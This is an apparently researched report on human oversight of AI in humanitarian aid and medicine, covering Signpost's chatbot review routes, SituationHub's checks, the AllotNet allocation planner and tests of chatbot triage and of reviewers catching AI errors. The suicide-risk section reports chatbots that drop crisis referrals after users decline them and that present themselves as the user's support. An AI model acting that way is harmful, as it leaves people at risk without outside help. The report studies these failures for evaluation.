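The team added the last standard after protection officers noticed that the chatbot was giving commands in an authoritative tone. Annan mentions only the first three standards when describing the pilot. The team also considered scoring accuracy separately, but decided that the four standards already covered some of what extra measures would add. A warm, clear reply that gave a clinic's old address could therefore pass if the scorer didn't know that the clinic had moved.

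At the end of the pilot, about 23 of every 100 drafts would have failed. The number of flawed replies that reached clients depends on how many of those 23 the reviewers noticed and fixed, which neither the pass rate nor the gain in speed measures. If reviewers caught 70%, the illustrative figure in the previous section, about seven flawed replies in every 100 still went out.

The speed figure is also hard to interpret, because either good drafts or careless reading could produce it. Someone who works 70% faster spends about 41% less time on each answer, so a reply that took ten minutes by hand now takes just under six, including checking the draft and rewriting it if necessary.

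### What Signpost's agents may now answer alone

The IRC concluded from the pilot that it needed agents that could recognise their own limits, check their answers for safety and "respond directly only when proven reliable". Signpost's 2025 roadmap set a deadline of 31 May for a risk framework to help its quality team recommend whether AI should talk to clients directly.

In an early design, Signpost tried to make its chatbot safe by having it compare each answer with 58 written rules before showing it to anyone. One rule required the chatbot to list its sources and never invent any "unless specifically instructed to". A caseworker would ignore that exception, but a model applying the rules literally could invent sources if instructed to.

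*Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI*, published by 3BL Media, describes the current version, SignpostChat. The November 2026 article is by the technology company Cisco, which funds Signpost. The IRC began with simulations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It then developed a triage method and tested it until the system behaved reliably in the test environment. Specialists also trained the agents to recognise conversations that show distress and pass them to a person.

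All messages now arrive in one shared queue, where the agent tags the topic and assesses the risk. It can then do one of three things:

- answer the question itself;
- answer, and flag the exchange for someone to review later;
- leave the question to a caseworker.

In the pilot, every client dealt with a person rather than directly with the model. In the new design, only clients whose messages the agent classifies as too sensitive to answer have that protection.

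Reviewing an answer after it has been sent works well when a correction can reach the person before they act on it. If a father asks which documents he needs to enrol his daughter in school next month, a caseworker can correct a mistake tomorrow. But a woman who asks where to sleep tonight may already be on her way to a closed shelter when the answer is reviewed. In the threshold formula, *r*, the probability that a review corrects the error, is close to zero for her, however good the reviewer is. Her question should go straight to a person, or the agent should answer it from a verified list.

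The design also depends on the agent's own assessment of risk. A message that it wrongly tags as routine may get no human attention unless the client complains. This could happen more often in some languages than others. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by the company Mozilla.ai based on a humanitarian use case, examined guardrails, tools that check a model's inputs or outputs against a written policy. It applied the same policies to answers in English and Farsi and found gaps between their scores, as well as faulty reasoning and inconsistency. If a service used such a guardrail to trigger escalation, an Iranian refugee's question might reach a caseworker if she asked it in English but not in Farsi.

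A statistical rule of thumb can show how many answers reviewers would need to check to establish that an agent is reliable. If they check *n* answers and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, they would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones, and repeat this for each language or country where the agent might behave differently. *AI that Works for All*, by the funder data.org, reports that the Signpost project it supported served 9,202 people. One checked answer per person would be enough for three such tests. The IRC has piloted its agents in eight countries, and the agents deal directly with clients in only some of them.

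### How long a Signpost client waits

The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty campaign group, writes that Signpost users get answers in less than 24 hours. This second-hand figure covers the whole service and may not apply to cases that the agent hands over. In a 2025 announcement, the IRC projected that SignpostChat would speed up response times by 99%. A 99% cut from 24 hours would leave about 14 minutes. Caseworkers could reply that fast only with a very short queue, so the agent would have to answer most questions alone to reach that average.

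The number of caseworkers matters more as the agent takes over the easy questions, because those left are the ones it classifies as unsafe to answer. Andre Heller, who took charge of Signpost in 2020, recalls that it grew from three employees to more than three hundred. In 2025, the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, European governments moved money to defence, and Signpost lost funding along with many other projects. The IRC merged Signpost's technology team with another. Heller does not report how many moderators remain. If their number falls while the agent attracts more users, the third route, which carries the most sensitive cases, could become the slowest part of the service.

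### SituationHub, where people check before publication

Signpost's clients read what the AI writes, while SituationHub produces crisis summaries for aid workers, who may use them to decide where to send help. Its maker, Data Friendly Space, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a document library and a language model summarises them. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, gives the organisation's account of how people check the results.

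The first check comes before the AI writes anything, when people choose which sources the library can use. After the system produces a summary, analysts review it with the technical team and often with local responders. This review is required for any summary intended for publication, whatever the system's confidence, and the summary stays unpublished by default. Analysts correct isolated errors by hand. They document recurring kinds of error and escalate them to the technical team, which can change the model's instructions or sources. The ration scheme in the first section had no such second step.

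Mahanta and Johnson describe several errors that went through this process. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the system took in government propaganda that read like ordinary crisis reporting. Source selection hadn't kept it out, and it was already in the system's analysis when the Myanmar Information Management Unit, a separate body, noticed it during a manual review. Data Friendly Space then excluded it from the material used to inform aid decisions. In another case, the system cited a UNICEF appeal document but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon, because the files were mistagged. A reviewer who checked only that the UNICEF document existed would have missed this error.

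In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system kept combining Gaza and the West Bank in its summaries. This understated how severe conditions were in Gaza and misrepresented the different needs in the West Bank. The team reconfigured the system to work at the level of governorates, the local administrative districts, because editing each summary would not have fixed the cause.

The system also picked up politically loaded terms from its sources. Some sources write "occupation forces" where others write "Israeli military", and some use "martyrs" or "resistance fighters". The reviewers had no correct term to restore. Data Friendly Space decided with aid workers in the area to leave certain organisations unnamed, to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that this makes the summaries less accurate as descriptions. They argue that people should make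 such a choice knowingly rather than leave it to the model's instructions.

The reviewers' knowledge of the place helped them catch these problems. A confidence score would probably have flagged none of them, because the text was fluent and each statement had a source.

Mahanta and Johnson recommend saving effort by matching the depth of review to the stakes. Reviewers would check background information only for obvious errors, and would read more closely anything that directly informs policy or the allocation of resources. But readers decide what a summary is for. A donor might divide a budget using a general overview that merges Gaza with the West Bank and was reviewed only as background. A service using this approach would need to review a summary again when someone wants to use it for a bigger decision.

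Mahanta and Johnson conclude from a set of errors that people caught that SituationHub shows that "hybrid intelligence works". They do not report how many summaries people reviewed or how long it took to correct errors, and they do not estimate how many errors reviewers missed. Their examples do show that review changed both the text and the system, so it was not purely nominal.

### Health chatbots and helpdesks

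Unlike Signpost's pilot, CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract patients in India, by default answers at once from a curated collection of medical information, and a doctor or patient coordinator verifies the answer afterwards. The patient doesn't have to wait, but may act on a wrong answer before an expert has seen it. ASHABot, a chatbot for India's community health workers, passes questions it can't answer to the workers' supervisors. The supervisors learned from answering but worried about the extra work and being held accountable.

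PROMPTS, run by Jacaranda Health in Kenya, and MomConnect, run by the South African government, send messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Women can write back with questions, and a helpdesk answers them. PROMPTS uses AI to sort the questions so that staff see urgent ones first. The software doesn't reject any questions, but if it classifies a description of heavy bleeding as routine, the woman who sent it waits behind everyone whose question was ranked higher.

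### A system that may not refuse

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes that software deciding which households get aid first "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. This is *asymmetric authority*, in which the system can approve or prioritise alone but only a person can refuse.

Asymmetric authority in effect sets the escalation threshold for refusals at zero, so every refusal goes to a person, however confident the system is, because a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. Nowak cites scandals such as Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme described earlier, as the reason to make this a hard constraint. He presents the rule as a weaker claim than saying human oversight fixes the harm algorithms do, since oversight often fails in practice.

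AllotNet works in four steps:

1. It converts a household's answers to an intake form into scores from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, using facts such as food consumption, income, shelter and disability.
2. It weights the criteria to produce a score for each household. Nowak wants it to learn the weights from people in many cultures, who would choose between recipients in a series of dilemmas.
3. It predicts how the household would fare under as many as 81 aid plans, which differ in how much of the shortfall they cover, how often they pay, how long they last and whether they provide cash, vouchers or food.
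4. It picks the plans with the most predicted benefit per dollar until the budget runs out.

A person then reviews the result and can veto plans, change the weights or ask for the reasons. The weights are easy to read, but the explanation does not cover the 12,677-parameter neural network that makes the predictions in the third step.

Nowak has so far trained AllotNet only on simulated people, in 5.6 million sessions. The real study has produced no usable data yet. The results below therefore show how the rule behaves in a simulation, and they are useful because every household and decision is visible.

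### When a low place in the queue is a refusal

In one test, Nowak gave the planner a budget of $12 million for 400,000 simulated households. Of the 272,508 households that could not afford their basic needs, the planner assigned aid to 109,650, or 40%. The other 162,858 got nothing, although the system had not rejected any of them.

Only 384 of the 1,000 neediest households, those with the highest scores in the second step, received a plan. Households that received plans ranked anywhere from 4th to 398,017th. The other 616 of the top 1,000 were slightly worse off than the 384 but more expensive to help, with basic needs costing a median of $163 a month, compared with $105.

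This follows from what the planner maximises. It calculates the benefit of a plan as

benefit = expected persistence × sum over the criteria of (weight × improvement in the score)

and then divides by the cost. Every criterion measures how badly off a household is, and none counts how many people live in it. Take two households of healthy adults, one with two members and one with eight, that can each afford half of their basic needs. AllotNet puts those needs at about $69 a month for the pair and $223 for the eight. Closing the gap counts as roughly the same benefit in both homes but costs about three times as much in the larger one. The planner therefore ranks the larger household far lower, even though the same spending plan would feed four times as many people.

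Nowak picks out three households from the test:

| | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by need | 4 | 281 | 221,544 |
| Share of basic needs it can't afford | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Monthly cost of basic needs | $78.50 | $271.97 | $106.13 |
| Aid per month | $32.10 | None | $5.90 |
| Total cost of the plan | $125.01 | – | $40.12 |
| Benefit, as the model scores it | 0.343 | – | 0.370 |

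Household B can afford almost nothing and gets no aid, while household C is nearly self-sufficient and gets a small payment because a few dollars close its gap. The model scores that payment as a larger benefit than the aid to household A.

Nowak attributes this to the objective, not to a fault in the planner. He writes that anyone working through the queue needs to know that it ranks needs by how cheaply the programme can close them, and that a programme that found the pattern unacceptable would have to add an explicit equity constraint.

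The planner also missed many poor households when Nowak applied it to real survey data, with a budget equal to a quarter of the households' total shortfall over three months. It left out 23% of the households with serious food insecurity in a Somali settlement for displaced people, 64% among refugees in Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh and 78% in a survey in Colombia. Some of the income and hardship data in these surveys were estimates. A simple rule of paying the households with the worst food scores first left out 19% to 43% on most of the datasets.

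One of Nowak's remedies, an "eligibility gate", ranks households by need and lets the planner consider only the top 15% or 30%. In the Somali survey, 32% of households had serious food insecurity, so a 15% gate could reach at most 47% of them even with a perfect ranking. In practice it missed 62% of them and left nearly half of the budget unspent. A household ranked just outside the top 15% is not "rejected" in AllotNet's terms, but it is in effect refused because no plan can include it.

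Asymmetric authority works best when approving one person doesn't leave less for others. If an insurer's software approves a scan for one patient, another can still have one, and a clinician can review each proposed denial separately. With a fixed aid budget, each approval leaves less for everyone further down the list. A reviewer who approves the 109,650 proposed plans also refuses the other 162,858 households, probably without opening any of their files.

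Reviewing those refusals individually would take 20 officers 271 working days at 30 cases a day each, the rate in the ration example, and every plan in the test lasted only three months. But the same team would need only about a day to review the 616 high-need households that the planner passed over. They would quickly notice how many of these were large families, and could change the planner's objective before any money went out. For the rest, a programme could review a random sample and tell each household that it will receive nothing in this round, so that it can appeal. Without that notice, a family may wait for months believing its turn is coming.

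### How far to trust these accounts

Organisations have reasons to describe their safeguards favourably. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found mission-driven organisations often adopt digital systems to show funders that they are transparent and legitimate. Its interviews with 15 practitioners suggest that caution about AI is common, and that uses central to an organisation's mission were still narrow pilots with human oversight. But only three of the 15 worked in humanitarian organisations, and the researchers recruited AI experts and senior technology leaders, who are better placed to explain how oversight is supposed to work than to report what moderators do in practice.

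The IRC's admission that its assistant failed one answer in four is more credible than the promised 99% improvement in response times, because the IRC had little to gain from publishing a figure that could hurt its image. Claims can also start to sound more certain as people repeat them. In Annan's article, staff "reported" working about 70% faster, while in the IRC's account the systems "increased staff productivity by nearly 70%".

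These descriptions are good evidence of what an organisation intends and who has the authority to send, correct or withhold an answer. They seldom include the error rates needed to calculate a catch rate. For Signpost, the IRC could estimate one part of that rate, how often moderators catch faults in the drafts they review, by adding 100 test questions with deliberately faulty drafts to their normal work and counting how many of the faults reach the test accounts.

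## Simulated tests of when AI systems hand over to clinicians

Researchers have measured how often medical AI fails to escalate a case that needs a clinician, mostly using written cases, actors playing patients, or old hospital records with known diagnoses. A system can also make the opposite mistake and escalate a case that doesn't need a clinician. In sorting patients by urgency, clinicians call these mistakes under-triage and over-triage, respectively.

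### Is there enough evidence for a diagnosis?

Some hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, which can limit them to small models. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger for clinician review in this setting on 1,605 past cases. In most of them, a small open model called Qwen3.5-4B questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and reached a diagnosis. The researchers then ran the same model again on the evidence it had collected, with its earlier reasoning and conclusion hidden, and had it rate on a five-level scale whether that evidence was enough to support a diagnosis. The half of the cases with the highest scores skipped review, and the other half went to a clinician.

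The main test used 551 records of seven common acute conditions, with the diagnosis in the record as the right answer. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Wrong diagnoses | Right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a clinician | 85 | 191 | 276 |
| Accepted without review | 3 | 272 | 275 |
| Total | 88 | 463 | 551 |

The trigger flagged 97% of the errors, but the AI's answer was right in about seven in ten of all flagged cases. No clinician took part, so the test does not show how many of the 85 errors a reviewer would have corrected.

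Other triggers did worse or needed more computing. When the researchers ranked cases by the probability the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis, the accepted half contained 28 errors instead of three. When they prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so no threshold could pick out the top half. Running the whole consultation five times and accepting only diagnoses on which the runs agreed let through three errors, but took five times as much computing.

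A hospital would first try the method on 120 to 300 of its own past cases, and the result would put all similar patients in one of three tiers:

1. **Single run:** the system accepts the top half after one consultation, if the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right.
2. **Five runs:** if one consultation fails that test, the system tries five and looks for agreement.
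3. **Full deferral:** if five also fail, every case goes to a clinician.

Qiu and colleagues simulated this trial 200 times for each group of patients, with a different random selection of past cases each time.

| Cases | Accepted diagnoses that were right after one run | Most common tier |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute conditions | 98.9% | Single run |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | Five runs |
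| 274 from many specialties | 55.5% | Full deferral |
| 181 with liver cancer | 98.9% | Full deferral |

The liver group ended up with every case deferred to clinicians because it had too little data. Only one of its 91 accepted diagnoses was wrong, but a trial of 120 cases yields about 60 accepted diagnoses, and a single error among those is enough to fail. A small clinic would face the same problem even with a good system.

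The mixed-specialty group failed because the model reasoned badly. In one tuberculosis case, three of the five runs obtained a positive test and still named another disease. A model can therefore misread the evidence and misdiagnose a patient even when the evidence score is high. A much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised the share of accepted diagnoses that were correct to 86%, still below even a relaxed target of 90%.

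In the main test, at the 95% target, the single-run tier used 1.34 consultations' worth of computing for each correct diagnosis it accepted, compared with 6.84 for five runs. These figures leave out clinicians' time. The study counts full deferral as zero, though it is probably the most expensive tier for a hospital. At an assumed ten minutes each, the 276 reviews in the main test would take 46 hours.

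### AMIE: sending every case to a physician

Google's diagnostic system AMIE does not have to select cases to escalate, because a physician must approve its advice in every case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that questions the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each message for advice specific to the patient and rewrites it if necessary. AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or follows up with the patient directly.

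The researchers, most of them from Google, tested AMIE with actors in 60 scenarios. They compared it with a group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. Each scenario had a known diagnosis, recommended next steps and ten warning signs to ask about.

AMIE withheld individual advice in 90% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92%) and more often than the physicians (72%). It also established 64% of the warning signs, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. The overseeing physician still had to decide without about a third of the warning signs, and reading the note carefully would not reveal a symptom that nobody had asked about.

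Overseeing physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the overseeing physicians' decisions favourably in only half. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison with clinicians is less reliable because the clinicians worked under unfamiliar rules, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates their performance.

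*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with real patients. In the study, 100 adults used a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro before an urgent care appointment in Boston. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as something to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and was to stop it if there was a risk of harm, serious distress or a request to end it. No supervising physician had to stop a conversation.

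Although there were no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, which removed the patients most likely to need an urgent handover. The study also excluded mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who had only a phone to use. The study supports using AMIE to prepare for a booked appointment under live supervision, but provides little evidence on whether AMIE would recognise an emergency on its own.

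### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A chatbot for the general public has no physician to review its drafts, so if it detects an emergency, it can usually only tell the user to get help.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for a limited group of users in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The product, which then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, had to choose one of four urgency levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

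The product's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers to emergency cases, or 52%. In all 33, it advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice was too urgent in 83 of 128 answers to patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from only four written cases covering two conditions. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 answers about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed none in a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta. The researchers conclude that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition is likely to develop.

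OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold".

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, provide some support for this objection. They ran the original 60 cases, without the 16 variations, through six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same four emergency cases, the models under-triaged:

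- 17% of the time with the original prompt;
- 50% when the case was in a patient's words and the model could answer freely;
- 21% when the case was in a patient's words and the model had to choose a letter.

The AI judges scored the recommendations in all the free-text "misses" as care within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. A person who followed that advice would probably be safe. The physician who audited the scoring also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

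The format can also distort results in the other direction. On an asthma case the researchers wrote themselves, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter at most 6 times in 25.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe, because the researchers had no access to it and tested only the kind of model it runs on.

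### Newer models and needless escalation

OpenAI has since replaced the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the product that opened to US adults in July runs on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and offers GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's assessment of its own product, reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs and missed referrals in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in answers from older models or other physicians.

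Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) independently tested ordinary ChatGPT, without connected medical records, and two other chatbots in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they asked each chatbot 150 questions about breathing problems, and respiratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that described an emergency, 4 were under-triaged by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 by Grok 4.1. These rates are not directly comparable with the 52%, because the questions were different and the chatbots answered in their own words.

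Two other tests measured both kinds of mistake. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 112 written psychiatric cases. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested an assistant called PHA in 772 simulated encounters.

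| Test | Who set the right answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Less urgent cases over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Three physicians | 33 of 64 (52%) | 83 of 128 (65%), home-care cases only |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | An AI pipeline that psychiatrists designed and checked | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 763 of 1,259 (61%) |
| PHA | At least three physicians per case | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 40 of 364 (11%) |

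The psychiatric test had equal numbers of cases at each level of urgency, but most services see far fewer emergencies than routine problems. Suppose that each week a service receives 20 psychiatric emergencies and 200 cases that need care within two days. At the rates in the study, the chatbots would miss about one emergency and send about 95 of the 200 to emergency care unnecessarily.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. But Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well and differed mostly in their thresholds between urgency levels. Adjusting these thresholds for each chatbot improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases. The chatbots' stated confidence would not have helped identify the 23 missed emergencies, because it was high for all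 of them.

PHA's developers set two limits before the test. To pass, the top of the statistical range had to be below 5% for missed urgent cases and below 30% for over-triage. PHA easily met the over-triage limit but failed the other, because its true miss rate could be as high as 9.8%. An organisation buying such a tool could ask for the same kind of test, with limits suited to its number of clinicians.

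### Suicide risk and what happens after a refusal

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the US suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios, each written with and without medical findings such as test results. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 cases. For a 27-year-old who had thought about a specific suicide method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the case contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the case also listed normal blood tests, which don't show whether someone is suicidal.

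All 32 of those answers lacked the banner but still advised seeing a professional within 24 to 48 hours. A crisis line can respond much sooner.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of 17 newer chatbots. In 2,550 scripted conversations that opened with suicidal thoughts, every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The researchers then had the simulated user decline this help up to ten times.

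Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five comparisons of successive versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

Repeating the referral is not clearly better, though. After a change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked whether the user was safe. The Claude models asked this in nearly every reply after a refusal, but rarely mentioned outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. A person might refuse a crisis line because they have no phone credit or fear that the police will come, and the chatbot can't help with either problem unless it asks why they refused.

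The chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Some scoring systems could partly reward this. The codebook in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) includes a check for a specific referral, but it also counts an invitation to keep talking as desirable.

An AI model scored the replies in the September test, and its scores matched a human rater's on 91% of the judgements they both made. Every conversation began with a real sign of risk, so the test measured missed referrals but not needless ones, and a chatbot that recommended a crisis line to every user would have scored very well.

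### What written cases leave out

Written cases are clearer than real messages. In the psychiatric test, the typical message was 564 words long and included every fact needed to judge the urgency, whereas a frightened person might just write "he's not making sense, what do I do". Real messages also contain other people's opinions. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a friend's mistaken reassurance or alarm to borderline cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 3% to 13%.

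Researchers disagree about whether this makes the tests too easy or too hard. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a product that misses emergencies when given clean information is unlikely to do better with incomplete information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can answer questions. In their test, 60% of the free-text responses gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could do so. They recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance and scoring the advice only after the chatbot has asked its questions.

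None of these tests measures whether people who receive the right advice reach a clinician. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, and others may have ignored the advice or had no way to get there.

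In one conversation from the September test, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for the United States and Britain and a website for finding help elsewhere. A user in a refugee settlement in Uganda would have to search that website for a crisis line that operates there and answers in their language. "See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" would count as correct in a triage test even if the only clinic will not open for another six days. An aid agency using such a chatbot would have to give it current clinic hours and have someone check that the patient arrived.

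## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The worked example of the catch rate assumed that reviewers spot 70% of the wrong decisions that reach them. Researchers can measure this share by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many errors they correct, and the result has usually been below 70%.

### Errors in drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, recruited 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington. Each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors:

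- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no mention that the symptoms could mean a blood clot;
- advice about stomach bugs for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected them all, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

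If the reviewers in the earlier example also caught only a third of the 40 errors that reached them, the catch rate would fall from 56% to 27%.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study does not show how many of these mistakes they would have made without a draft. But a physician who answers a parent from scratch at least has to think about what might be wrong with the child.

### Wrong advice on mammograms and diagnoses

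A study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists in the study rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

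| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to rate the mammogram correctly as the least experienced, but they still did so less than half the time. The table compares accuracy after wrong and correct suggestions, and has no results for radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists, so wrong suggestions may have lowered accuracy, relative to reading alone, by less than the gap between the columns.

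The same caution applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

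The physicians given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed version. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, though the flawed version contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 37 points.

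### Better answers overall, but weak resistance to wrong ones

Someone who often accepts wrong advice from an AI can still make better decisions with it than without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both the gain in accuracy and the reliance on wrong advice. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and citations of an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. The researchers did not need to plant errors, because CORA made enough without them.

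The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But when a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (65%).

The outcome depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
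|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right more often when its citations supported its answer, so the citations were a useful signal overall. But when they supported a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA convincing may have read the citations more generously.

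Other trials show the opposite problem, in which people underuse good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

### Overseers of a discriminatory system

An AI system used in hiring or lending can favour one group across hundreds of decisions even when its individual recommendations look reasonable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct this kind of bias.

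In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train machine-learning models to recommend applicants for jobs and loans. The "generic" models, which took gender and nationality into account, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

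Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third worked without AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic model. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected their grade.

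The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair model, they no longer did, and the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The model still changed which group they favoured, though a manager looking at the override rate would have thought they were judging independently. A slight influence in the same direction on every decision can produce discrimination even if overseers reject many of the recommendations.

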